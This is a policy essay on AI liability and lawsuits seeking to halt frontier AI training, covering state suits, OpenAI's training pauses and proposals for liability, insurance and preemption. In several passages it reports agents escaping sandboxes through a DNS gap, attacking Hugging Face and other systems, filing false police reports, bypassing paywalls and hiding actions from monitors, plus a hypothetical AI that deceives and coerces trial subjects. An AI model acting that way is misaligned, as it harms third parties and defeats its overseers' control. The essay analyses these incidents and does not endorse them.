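The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis because California has a computer-crime statute. But that statute mainly punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and the complaint says OpenAI did not discover the July attack until days later. Another California law stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously, but the developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability. No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits' challenge to that practice relies on public nuisance and on California's general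 policy of promoting safe AI.

The companies can use the same policy in their defence. In SB 53, California's legislature chose to make large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, not to stop them from training better models. The state's Supreme Court has held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. This defence might fail because SB 53 regulates frontier development without expressly approving it, but a judge who is reluctant to set national AI policy could still find it attractive. OpenAI made a broader argument in an earlier case, in which a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company proved it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing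 OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

The nonprofits also need standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the dangers of AI. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court accepted an organisation's diversion of resources as a loss, provided the spending served an existing mission and was separate from the cost of suing. Public Citizen, an established consumer group, should find this easier to show than a group formed to campaign about AI. The groups would still have to trace their spending to each of the five companies.

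The evidence of danger has the same problem. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents. OpenAI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into the Australian health database. Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and went around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These incidents are weak evidence that research at Google or SpaceX is dangerous, and a judge could find that what one company's agents did doesn't justify stopping a rival's research.

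The nonprofits have an advantage over Florida in location. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are close by, so a California judge could enforce an order against the people who decide what to train. But if the nonprofits want an order before trial, California law generally requires them, unlike a state, to post security for what the companies would lose if the order later proved wrong. The security for a freeze on five frontier developers could be far more than a nonprofit can afford.

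By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. There appears to have been no ruling since.

### How safety warnings became evidence

All three sets of plaintiffs use what the companies have published. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, and OpenAI has made many such statements.

After the July attack, OpenAI promised a technical report for everyone to learn from, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI's public account describes how its sandboxes worked. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which a model can run code without affecting the outside world. On 26 August the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said agents could now get around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It published six more reports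 of misaligned behaviour in September. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Florida's motion cites the attack alongside warnings from OpenAI's leaders. Paul Christiano, a new board member, had written that he saw "a meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near future, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk enough. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had called for "broader interventions". Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

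Altman's sentence is the most useful of the three to Florida because it is close to the order the state wants. OpenAI can hardly call it unreasonable to make a developer prove a model is controllable before training it. The remaining dispute is over who judges the proof, which Altman left to OpenAI and Florida wants to give to an outsider.

The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly, and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's recent statement to investors about insurance. A 2023 class action that asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products had already quoted Altman's remark, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. The Hawaii plaintiff also quoted the remark,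 but conceded that Altman was probably joking.

These forecasts are weaker evidence than the incident reports. They show that the executives knew of a danger, which helps with foreseeability, but a judge cannot tell from a 25% chance of disaster at some unstated time what the next model will do. A report that agents left a sandbox and attacked a named company describes what happened, how it happened and what might have prevented it. Warnings from people who have quit, such as the researcher Jacob Coxon in Florida's motion, are easier for the companies to dismiss as opinion, and the plaintiffs would probably have to call those people as witnesses at trial.

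### Whether the suits teach developers to say less

Suppose two equally dangerous developers each have ten incidents in which an agent tries to leave its sandbox. If one publishes all ten and the other publishes only the two that outsiders noticed, a plaintiff has five times as many incidents to cite against the first. Florida has sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, whose agents have also broken rules. OpenAI's much larger user base and the Florida State shooting explain that choice better than its candour does, but a lawyer advising a rival would still notice how much of the material in the motion came from OpenAI's own people.

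Developers also face legal risk if they stay silent about dangers. Florida is suing OpenAI for failure to warn, and accuses it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Those claims would now be much stronger if OpenAI had kept the July attack quiet. A company that sells shares to the public can also be liable for leaving out important risks. This applied to Anthropic when it wrote its warnings for investors, and it will apply to OpenAI, which is preparing its own listing.

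Developers don't fully control what outsiders learn about incidents, either. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Regulators can demand records. Bot Mutiny relays press reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands about safety incidents, and that the EU's AI Office has asked both for information.

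So far OpenAI has kept publishing. On 23 October, after Florida and the eight states had acted, it described new ways its agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days after the nonprofits sued, has a section on incident response and disclosure. Two posts by one company are weak evidence, since nobody outside the company knows what its lawyers removed.

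Developers are most likely to stop disclosing incidents that no outsider witnessed. If an agent tries to escape and monitoring software stops it, there is no victim to notify, and SB 53 usually doesn't require a report because nobody was hurt. These near misses are also the most useful incidents for other developers to learn about, because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Executives may also share fewer personal forecasts. That would matter less for safety than losing reports of near misses, but the public would know less about what the people building AI expect.

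### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in less than three months. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said in *Pacing our model development* that it was slowing some of its most advanced training to speed up work on safeguards.

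The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its best models, and all use of them with tools such as web browsers, after an agent found a gap in its training sandbox and used it to reach a public chatbot. The gap was through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI said a configuration error had caused the gap and that it had contained the incident.

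The dates rule out Florida's motion as the cause of OpenAI's pause, though some accounts give that impression. Bot Mutiny, for example, wrote in mid-November that OpenAI had paused after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 25 September | It announces that the pause continues |
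| 28 September | Florida files its motion |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 23 October | OpenAI publishes an account of the pause and the restart |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's own figure of 11 days, so the pause began about eight days before the motion. OpenAI had reason enough to stop because a model had just found a way out of its sandbox. Legal exposure may also have played some part, since Florida's lawsuit had been pending since June and a second escape would have looked much worse to a jury than the first.

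OpenAI used the time to cut its training environments off from the internet and have teams of agents try to break out of them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the exercise also helped companies outside the AI industry. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

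OpenAI resumed frontier training on its own judgment three days after Florida asked for a court order requiring independent approval. Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Florida's proposed order would have required verification before training resumed. That might have taken weeks longer, but it would have improved safety.

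No rival appears to have stopped training because OpenAI had. Anthropic separately chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks. During the pause, the heads of the leading developers went to the White House to sign their accord, which doesn't limit the speed of development. An 11-day stop is a short delay, about 3% of a year, but Florida's order could last as long as the lawsuit, possibly years.

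### Binding one developer or five

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered Florida by asking for rules that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The facts support this request, though it also suits OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes in their own tests, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions recorded in Britain came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. But if OpenAI deceived consumers, Florida may act against it without first suing everyone else, so the other companies' incidents are not a defence.

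| Action | Who would have to stop | What they would have to stop developing | When they could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's motion | OpenAI | Any new model | When an independent third party approves |
| Eight states' suits | OpenAI | Self-improving models | When OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Nonprofits' suit | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit | Anything better than their best current model | When the technology is under control, in one plaintiff's words |

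If a judge stopped only OpenAI for a year, its customers could move to Claude or Gemini, and its rivals would have a year to build a lead. The rivals might slow down a little with one competitor gone, but in Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. OpenAI would therefore bear nearly all the burden of a modest gain in safety. It would also have strong reason to appeal and to ask legislators to restrict its rivals too.

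An order against all five developers would remove most of that disadvantage. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a judge's order over their objections have not conspired. A joint settlement would be riskier. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that drug companies could break antitrust law by settling a patent suit on terms that delayed a competing product, and AI subscribers could make a similar complaint if the five developers settled by agreeing to slow down.

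However, the freeze the nonprofits want would affect the five companies unequally, because each would be limited to the level of its own best model. If the best systems of three developers scored 100, 90 and 60 on some test of ability, the third could not release one that scored 61, even though its rivals could keep selling much better ones. The leader would keep its position for as long as the order lasted. A single ceiling for all the companies would be fairer to those that are behind, but it would let them add capability during what was meant to be a freeze.

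The request also gives developers a reason to hurry. A company that expects a judge to freeze its AI at the current level of capability benefits from raising that level before the ruling, and a stronger model finished in time might count as "current" even if the public had never used it. No developer is known to have done this, and a freeze still looks too unlikely to plan around. If the judge began to seem sympathetic to the request, development could be fastest in the months before the decision.

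Many developers are outside all of these cases. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral could continue, as could any new company that hired frustrated researchers from the five. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba could too, and American courts have little power over their research. Moonshot judged in July that its best model still trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a short freeze would narrow the American lead without necessarily ending it. Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy, but the longer the freeze lasted, the more likely they would be to pass the level at which the five had stopped.

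## Proposals to change who pays for AI harm

A liability rule lets a developer build something but changes what it pays if harm results, whereas an injunction stops it from building. Of the leading proposals for new liability rules, two would protect developers from some suits in return for safety work, and two others would make them pay for more of the harm than ordinary tort law can.

### Certification in exchange for protection

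Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If that body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could no longer bring tort claims against the developer over customers' misuse of its models. Someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using one of that developer's models could still sue the fraudster.

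Ball's proposal would not affect consumer-protection or civil-rights claims. The protection it offers developers also wouldn't cover harm that no customer intended, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose that protection.

The government could authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks they would adapt faster than a single regulator. But competition can reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings. Ball's main safeguard is that the government could withdraw a lenient body's authorisation. That would work only if officials noticed the leniency before an accident revealed it.

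A voluntary scheme that protects certified developers from liability appeals more to companies that could pay for the harm they cause than to those that could not. Suppose certification costs $30 million a year in audits and delays, and a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of owing $20 billion over misuse. A company with $50 billion in assets has an expected liability of $100 million a year, so it gains $70 million by joining. A start-up with $1 billion in assets can lose only that amount, so its expected liability is $5 million a year and it stays out. It might join if business customers refused to buy uncertified models.

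Certification would weaken the legal pressure that one company's precautions put on its rivals. If one developer had a better filter for weapons requests, a victim of misuse could no longer cite it in court against a certified developer that lacked it. The private certifying body would have to notice the filter and raise its own standard. But that body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. Ball counts this as a side benefit, but it may be one of the best arguments for his plan.

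### The Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) offered developers broader protection from liability in return for less oversight. It covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a frontier model's help, or from the model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

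A developer would have owed nothing for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have had to write and publish its own safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results. It could also have qualified by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

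Under the $1 billion threshold, a merely careless developer could have owed less for a larger disaster. If the agents it let loose destroyed $900 million of property, it could have owed the full amount, but if they destroyed $1.1 billion, it would have owed nothing.

The shield would have helped rich developers most. A start-up with $200 million couldn't pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe anyway, so the shield would have saved it little. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, but it could still pay for many disasters above the threshold. The bill would have removed liability in cases where a large company has enough money for the threat of damages to deter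 it.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have protected Anthropic too, so opposing it went against the company's immediate financial interest, though it suited a company that markets itself on safety. Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which required published safety plans and made developers liable when their models caused children severe emotional distress, injury or death.

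Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness were an unusually low bar for a highly dangerous activity, where liability typically doesn't depend on fault. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection in return for very little.

SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. Its last committee deadline passed on 22 May, and it went back to the Assignments Committee the same day (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Five days later the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The House vote was 110–0 (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker had signed SB 315 by 6 July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

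SB 315 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors to check their compliance. It takes effect in 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million. It gives victims no new right to sue, so ordinary tort law still determines who pays for a catastrophe in Illinois. The two companies had fought over immunity, but both supported the audits.

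### What nuclear power and vaccines show about limits

Congress has previously limited businesses' liability for dangerous but useful products. In the 1950s, companies told Congress they wouldn't build nuclear power stations if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires operators to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments total about $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims.

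No accident at an American nuclear power station has come near the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million over the worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979. A more serious accident could cost far more than the limit. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, more than eleven times the American limit.

Lawsuits can drive companies out of a useful market, as happened with childhood vaccines. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed only nine suits against makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

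Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine dose prevents. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless to get compensation from it. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the 1986 law bars suits claiming that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs.

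| | Who pays the victims | What companies are spared | Government check before sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Operators' insurance, then a charge on every reactor | Liability above about $16.3 billion | Licence for each reactor |
| Childhood vaccines | A fund that a tax on doses pays for | Suits over design, and most others unless the victim has applied to the fund | Approval of each vaccine |
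| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, unless the developer was reckless or someone else can pay | All liability for critical harms | None |

Both older schemes gave victims a source of money and had the government inspect the product first, but SB 3444 did neither. Developers also can't yet cite a retreat like the vaccine makers', since they have kept releasing models while the suits against them multiplied.

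### Punitive damages for accidents that reveal a larger danger

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. If a small accident showed that a system could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. Courts would collect these damages before a catastrophe happened because they could not collect them after one that bankrupted the developer or left no working courts.

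In one of Weil's examples, a company tells an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. Compensation for their illness might be modest, but the accident would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive and coerce people to reach its goals. A more capable system with that flaw could do enormous damage.

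The punitive award equals the expected yearly harm that the developer could not pay for, divided by the yearly chance of a small accident of the same kind. This is *r* × (*H* − *A*) / *q*, where *r* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* its cost, *A* the developer's assets and *q* the yearly chance of the small accident. If a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, of which the developer already bears $20 million. If small accidents have a 10% chance each year, a punitive award of $9.8 billion makes the developer bear the remaining $980 million a year on average.

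If the chance of a small accident is only 1%, the award has to be $98 billion, almost five times what the developer owns. Weil's plan therefore works best for dangers that often cause small accidents before a large one, and badly for a system that behaves well until it causes a disaster.

The chance of catastrophe is also very hard to prove. One expert might put it at 0.01% and another at 1%, which would move the award in the first case from under $1 billion to $98 billion. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the people in the drug trial had suffered $5 million of harm, an award of $9.8 billion would be 1,960 times as large. Most states also allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop. A fee set by statute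 might be more practical than asking a jury to price the risk of catastrophe.

Compared with a cap, Weil's rule would slow the developers taking the largest risks while they could still pay. Tan's model uses a charge on the firm that deploys an unsafe system for the same purpose, although the firm would owe it after the catastrophe. However, the prospect of a $9.8 billion award under Weil's rule would give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems, so an insurer might demand to see their records.

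### Making rivals pay what a failed developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman modelled the idea on the funds through which American insurance companies pay the policyholders of an insurer that fails.

In an industry of five developers with $20 billion in assets each, one that causes $100 billion of harm can pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. If its four rivals must split the remaining $80 billion, each owes $20 billion. The victims then receive everything they are owed instead of a fifth of it, but the rivals also lose all their assets. A single accident therefore bankrupts the whole industry, including the careful companies.

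Suppose each of the five developers has a 1% chance a year of causing such a catastrophe. Each developer's expected liability for its own accidents would be $200 million a year. Friedman's scheme would add $200 million for each of its four rivals, bringing the total to $1 billion. The table shows how much one developer would gain from cutting a risk from 1% to 0.5%.

| Whose risk falls by half | Value to one developer today | Value under shared liability |
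|---|---|---|
| Its own | $100 million | $100 million |
| One rival's | Nothing | $100 million |
| All five developers' | $100 million | $500 million |

The scheme gives a developer a new reason to care about the safety of other companies' models, but no additional reason to make its own safer. Friedman expects developers to create and share alignment tools, which can reduce the danger at every company that uses them. The arithmetic supports this expectation, since a tool that cost $300 million and halved every developer's risk would lose its maker money today but would pay for itself under shared liability.

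Monitoring is harder to organise. If inspecting one rival cost $200 million and halved its risk, the other four developers would save $400 million in total but only $100 million each. None would pay for the inspection on its own, and each would prefer the other three to pay. They could agree to split the cost at $50 million each, but agreements among competitors carry antitrust risk. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive in court, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

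An exemption would also make collusion easier. Slower development may be the cheapest way to reduce the shared risk, and it would save the companies money. They would also have a new reason to keep out poorly funded newcomers. If one of the four rivals had only $5 billion, each of the other three would have to pay $25 billion, more than it owns, to compensate the victims in full. Established developers could then sincerely argue that the law should bar any company without a large reserve.

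Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and revenue. Suppose shares depended on computing power alone and four companies each owed $20 billion. If one doubled its computing power, its bill would rise to $32 billion and the others would owe $16 billion each. This would act as a tax on growth and might slow the race. But the formula would treat a careful company and a reckless one alike if both used the same amount of computing power.

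Spreading the cost could also encourage recklessness, which economists call moral hazard. Under Friedman's simplest safeguard, rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has spent all it has. He also considers letting payments start earlier, to keep a company in business if it is close to an important safety breakthrough. But if rivals started paying after the first $10 billion, halving its own risk would be worth $50 million to a developer instead of $100 million. He suggests that the rivals' money could be a loan, which would restore some of the incentive.

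Evidence from insurance guaranty funds is discouraging. *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) tested whether American insurers watched one another more closely once state laws made them share the cost of insurer failures. Investments instead became riskier at insurers owned by shareholders, but not at those owned by policyholders. One likely reason is that the funds gave policyholders less cause to avoid a risky insurer. That reason doesn't carry over to AI, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have chosen the developer.

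Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect every plant and grade it in front of other companies' chief executives. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the operators believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. But the shared charge was then only $5 million a reactor, so liability can't have been their main reason for founding the institute. Most of them were regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by letting each other into their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one would see the other's unreleased products.

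Free-riding therefore looks more likely than close monitoring unless the law also provides for independent inspectors and splits the cost among the companies. Inspections that rivals trust might also make mutual restraint easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Insurance

An insurer that covered several AI developers could in principle inspect them all, charge the riskier ones more and keep each one's secrets from the others. Its premiums would turn a distant risk of bankruptcy into a cost that managers had to pay every year.

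The market is still far too small for that. Insurers are trying to keep AI out of their ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings reported in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers have added these exclusions to few policies so far, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI accident.

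Some insurers now sell dedicated AI cover, but it has significant gaps. Some policies pay only if the customer was using a listed model for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, a category that includes every large language model.

Developers have trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* adds that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive helps a company set money aside, but it doesn't give an outside insurer a reason to object to a risky launch.

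Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that cover for some AI liabilities may not be available at all. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

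Companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. Still, the figures support the warning. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers with as much cash as Anthropic would together have $659 billion, about 4% of that amount.

National Law Review predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did. Ordinary policies at first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and eventually a separate market developed. Nuclear insurance is a less hopeful precedent. In 1957, private insurers would cover a reactor for $60 million, or about $670 million in 2024 prices. They now offer $500 million, which is less in real terms.

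Small insurance policies can't change how large AI developers behave. A policy that covers $300 million would never cost more than $300 million, and Anthropic took in that much in less than two days during the third quarter of 2026. The premium would barely affect a developer's decision about whether to launch a month early. Insurance may have more influence on the hospitals and banks that buy AI. If their own policies exclude it, they will ask developers to promise compensation in the contract, and a rich developer can make that promise more credibly than a start-up.

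### Rich incumbents, useful products and foreign rivals

Critics of stricter liability say it would protect the leading developers, because only they could afford the insurance, the lawyers and the occasional large award. This is a fair objection to compulsory flat-rate insurance. Weil's proposal would require less cover for less dangerous systems, which would spare most newcomers that burden. Without compulsory insurance, strict liability favors start-ups that have too little money to pay a large award. The Illinois shield would have shifted the advantage back to wealthy developers.

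Better evidence supports the fear that liability would slow useful products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), studies what happened after a company called Vitek sold faulty jaw implants and went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost tens of millions of dollars. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell by about 36% compared with other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers from most of these suits.

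AI has a supply chain similar to that of medical implants. A developer may earn very little from each conversation in a small company's medical app, yet be the only defendant with money if the app harms someone and its maker goes out of business. Families who sued Google over Character.AI were in much the same position as Vitek's patients. A developer worried about such suits could forbid medical uses, and patients would lose any benefit from the apps. Galasso and Luo's result is therefore a reason to be careful about who in the chain pays. It is weaker evidence against making a developer pay for harm caused by a product it sells directly, because OpenAI can't abandon ChatGPT the way DuPont could abandon implants, at almost no cost to itself.

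Liability can also encourage innovation by making safer designs more valuable. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers and found that liability costs raised research spending by about 15% for the average company, and lowered it only where those costs were very high. The study covered ordinary manufactured goods, so nobody knows how high liability costs would have to be to reduce AI research, but moderate liability needn't mean fewer products.

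The last objection is that liability would drive development abroad. A developer can't escape liability just by moving its researchers, because American victims can sue any company that sells to Americans and has assets in the country. It would have to give up its American customers as well. The objection is stronger for rivals such as DeepSeek, which American courts can hardly reach. None of the four designs solves that problem, and Friedman's would make it slightly worse, because only companies within reach of American courts would share the bill.

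### Federal bills to override state law

Congress could replace state AI laws with a single national rule, which lawyers call preemption. Technology companies argue that differing state laws are costly. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt at broad preemption by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

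In June, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the most detailed plan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but let them regulate its use. In exchange, large developers would have to admit licensed auditors every six months and could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

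The November elections weakened the case for a broad freeze. Democrats won both houses and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte, the bill's co-author, had not agreed to the changes. By the start of December, Congress had passed no preemption law.

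The wording of a federal law that overrides state AI rules could decide whether victims can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked patients' negligence claims over devices that regulators had approved. A year later, it allowed a patient's claim over a drug because Congress had written the drug law differently. A ban on state rules about AI development might likewise block a claim that a developer should have tested its model for longer, unless Congress preserved such claims.

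A three-year freeze that began in 2027 would also stop Illinois from starting its audits in 2028. A federal minimum would leave those audits and other stricter state rules in place. It would bind every developer that sells in the United States, so it would come closer to a common rule than any one state's law.
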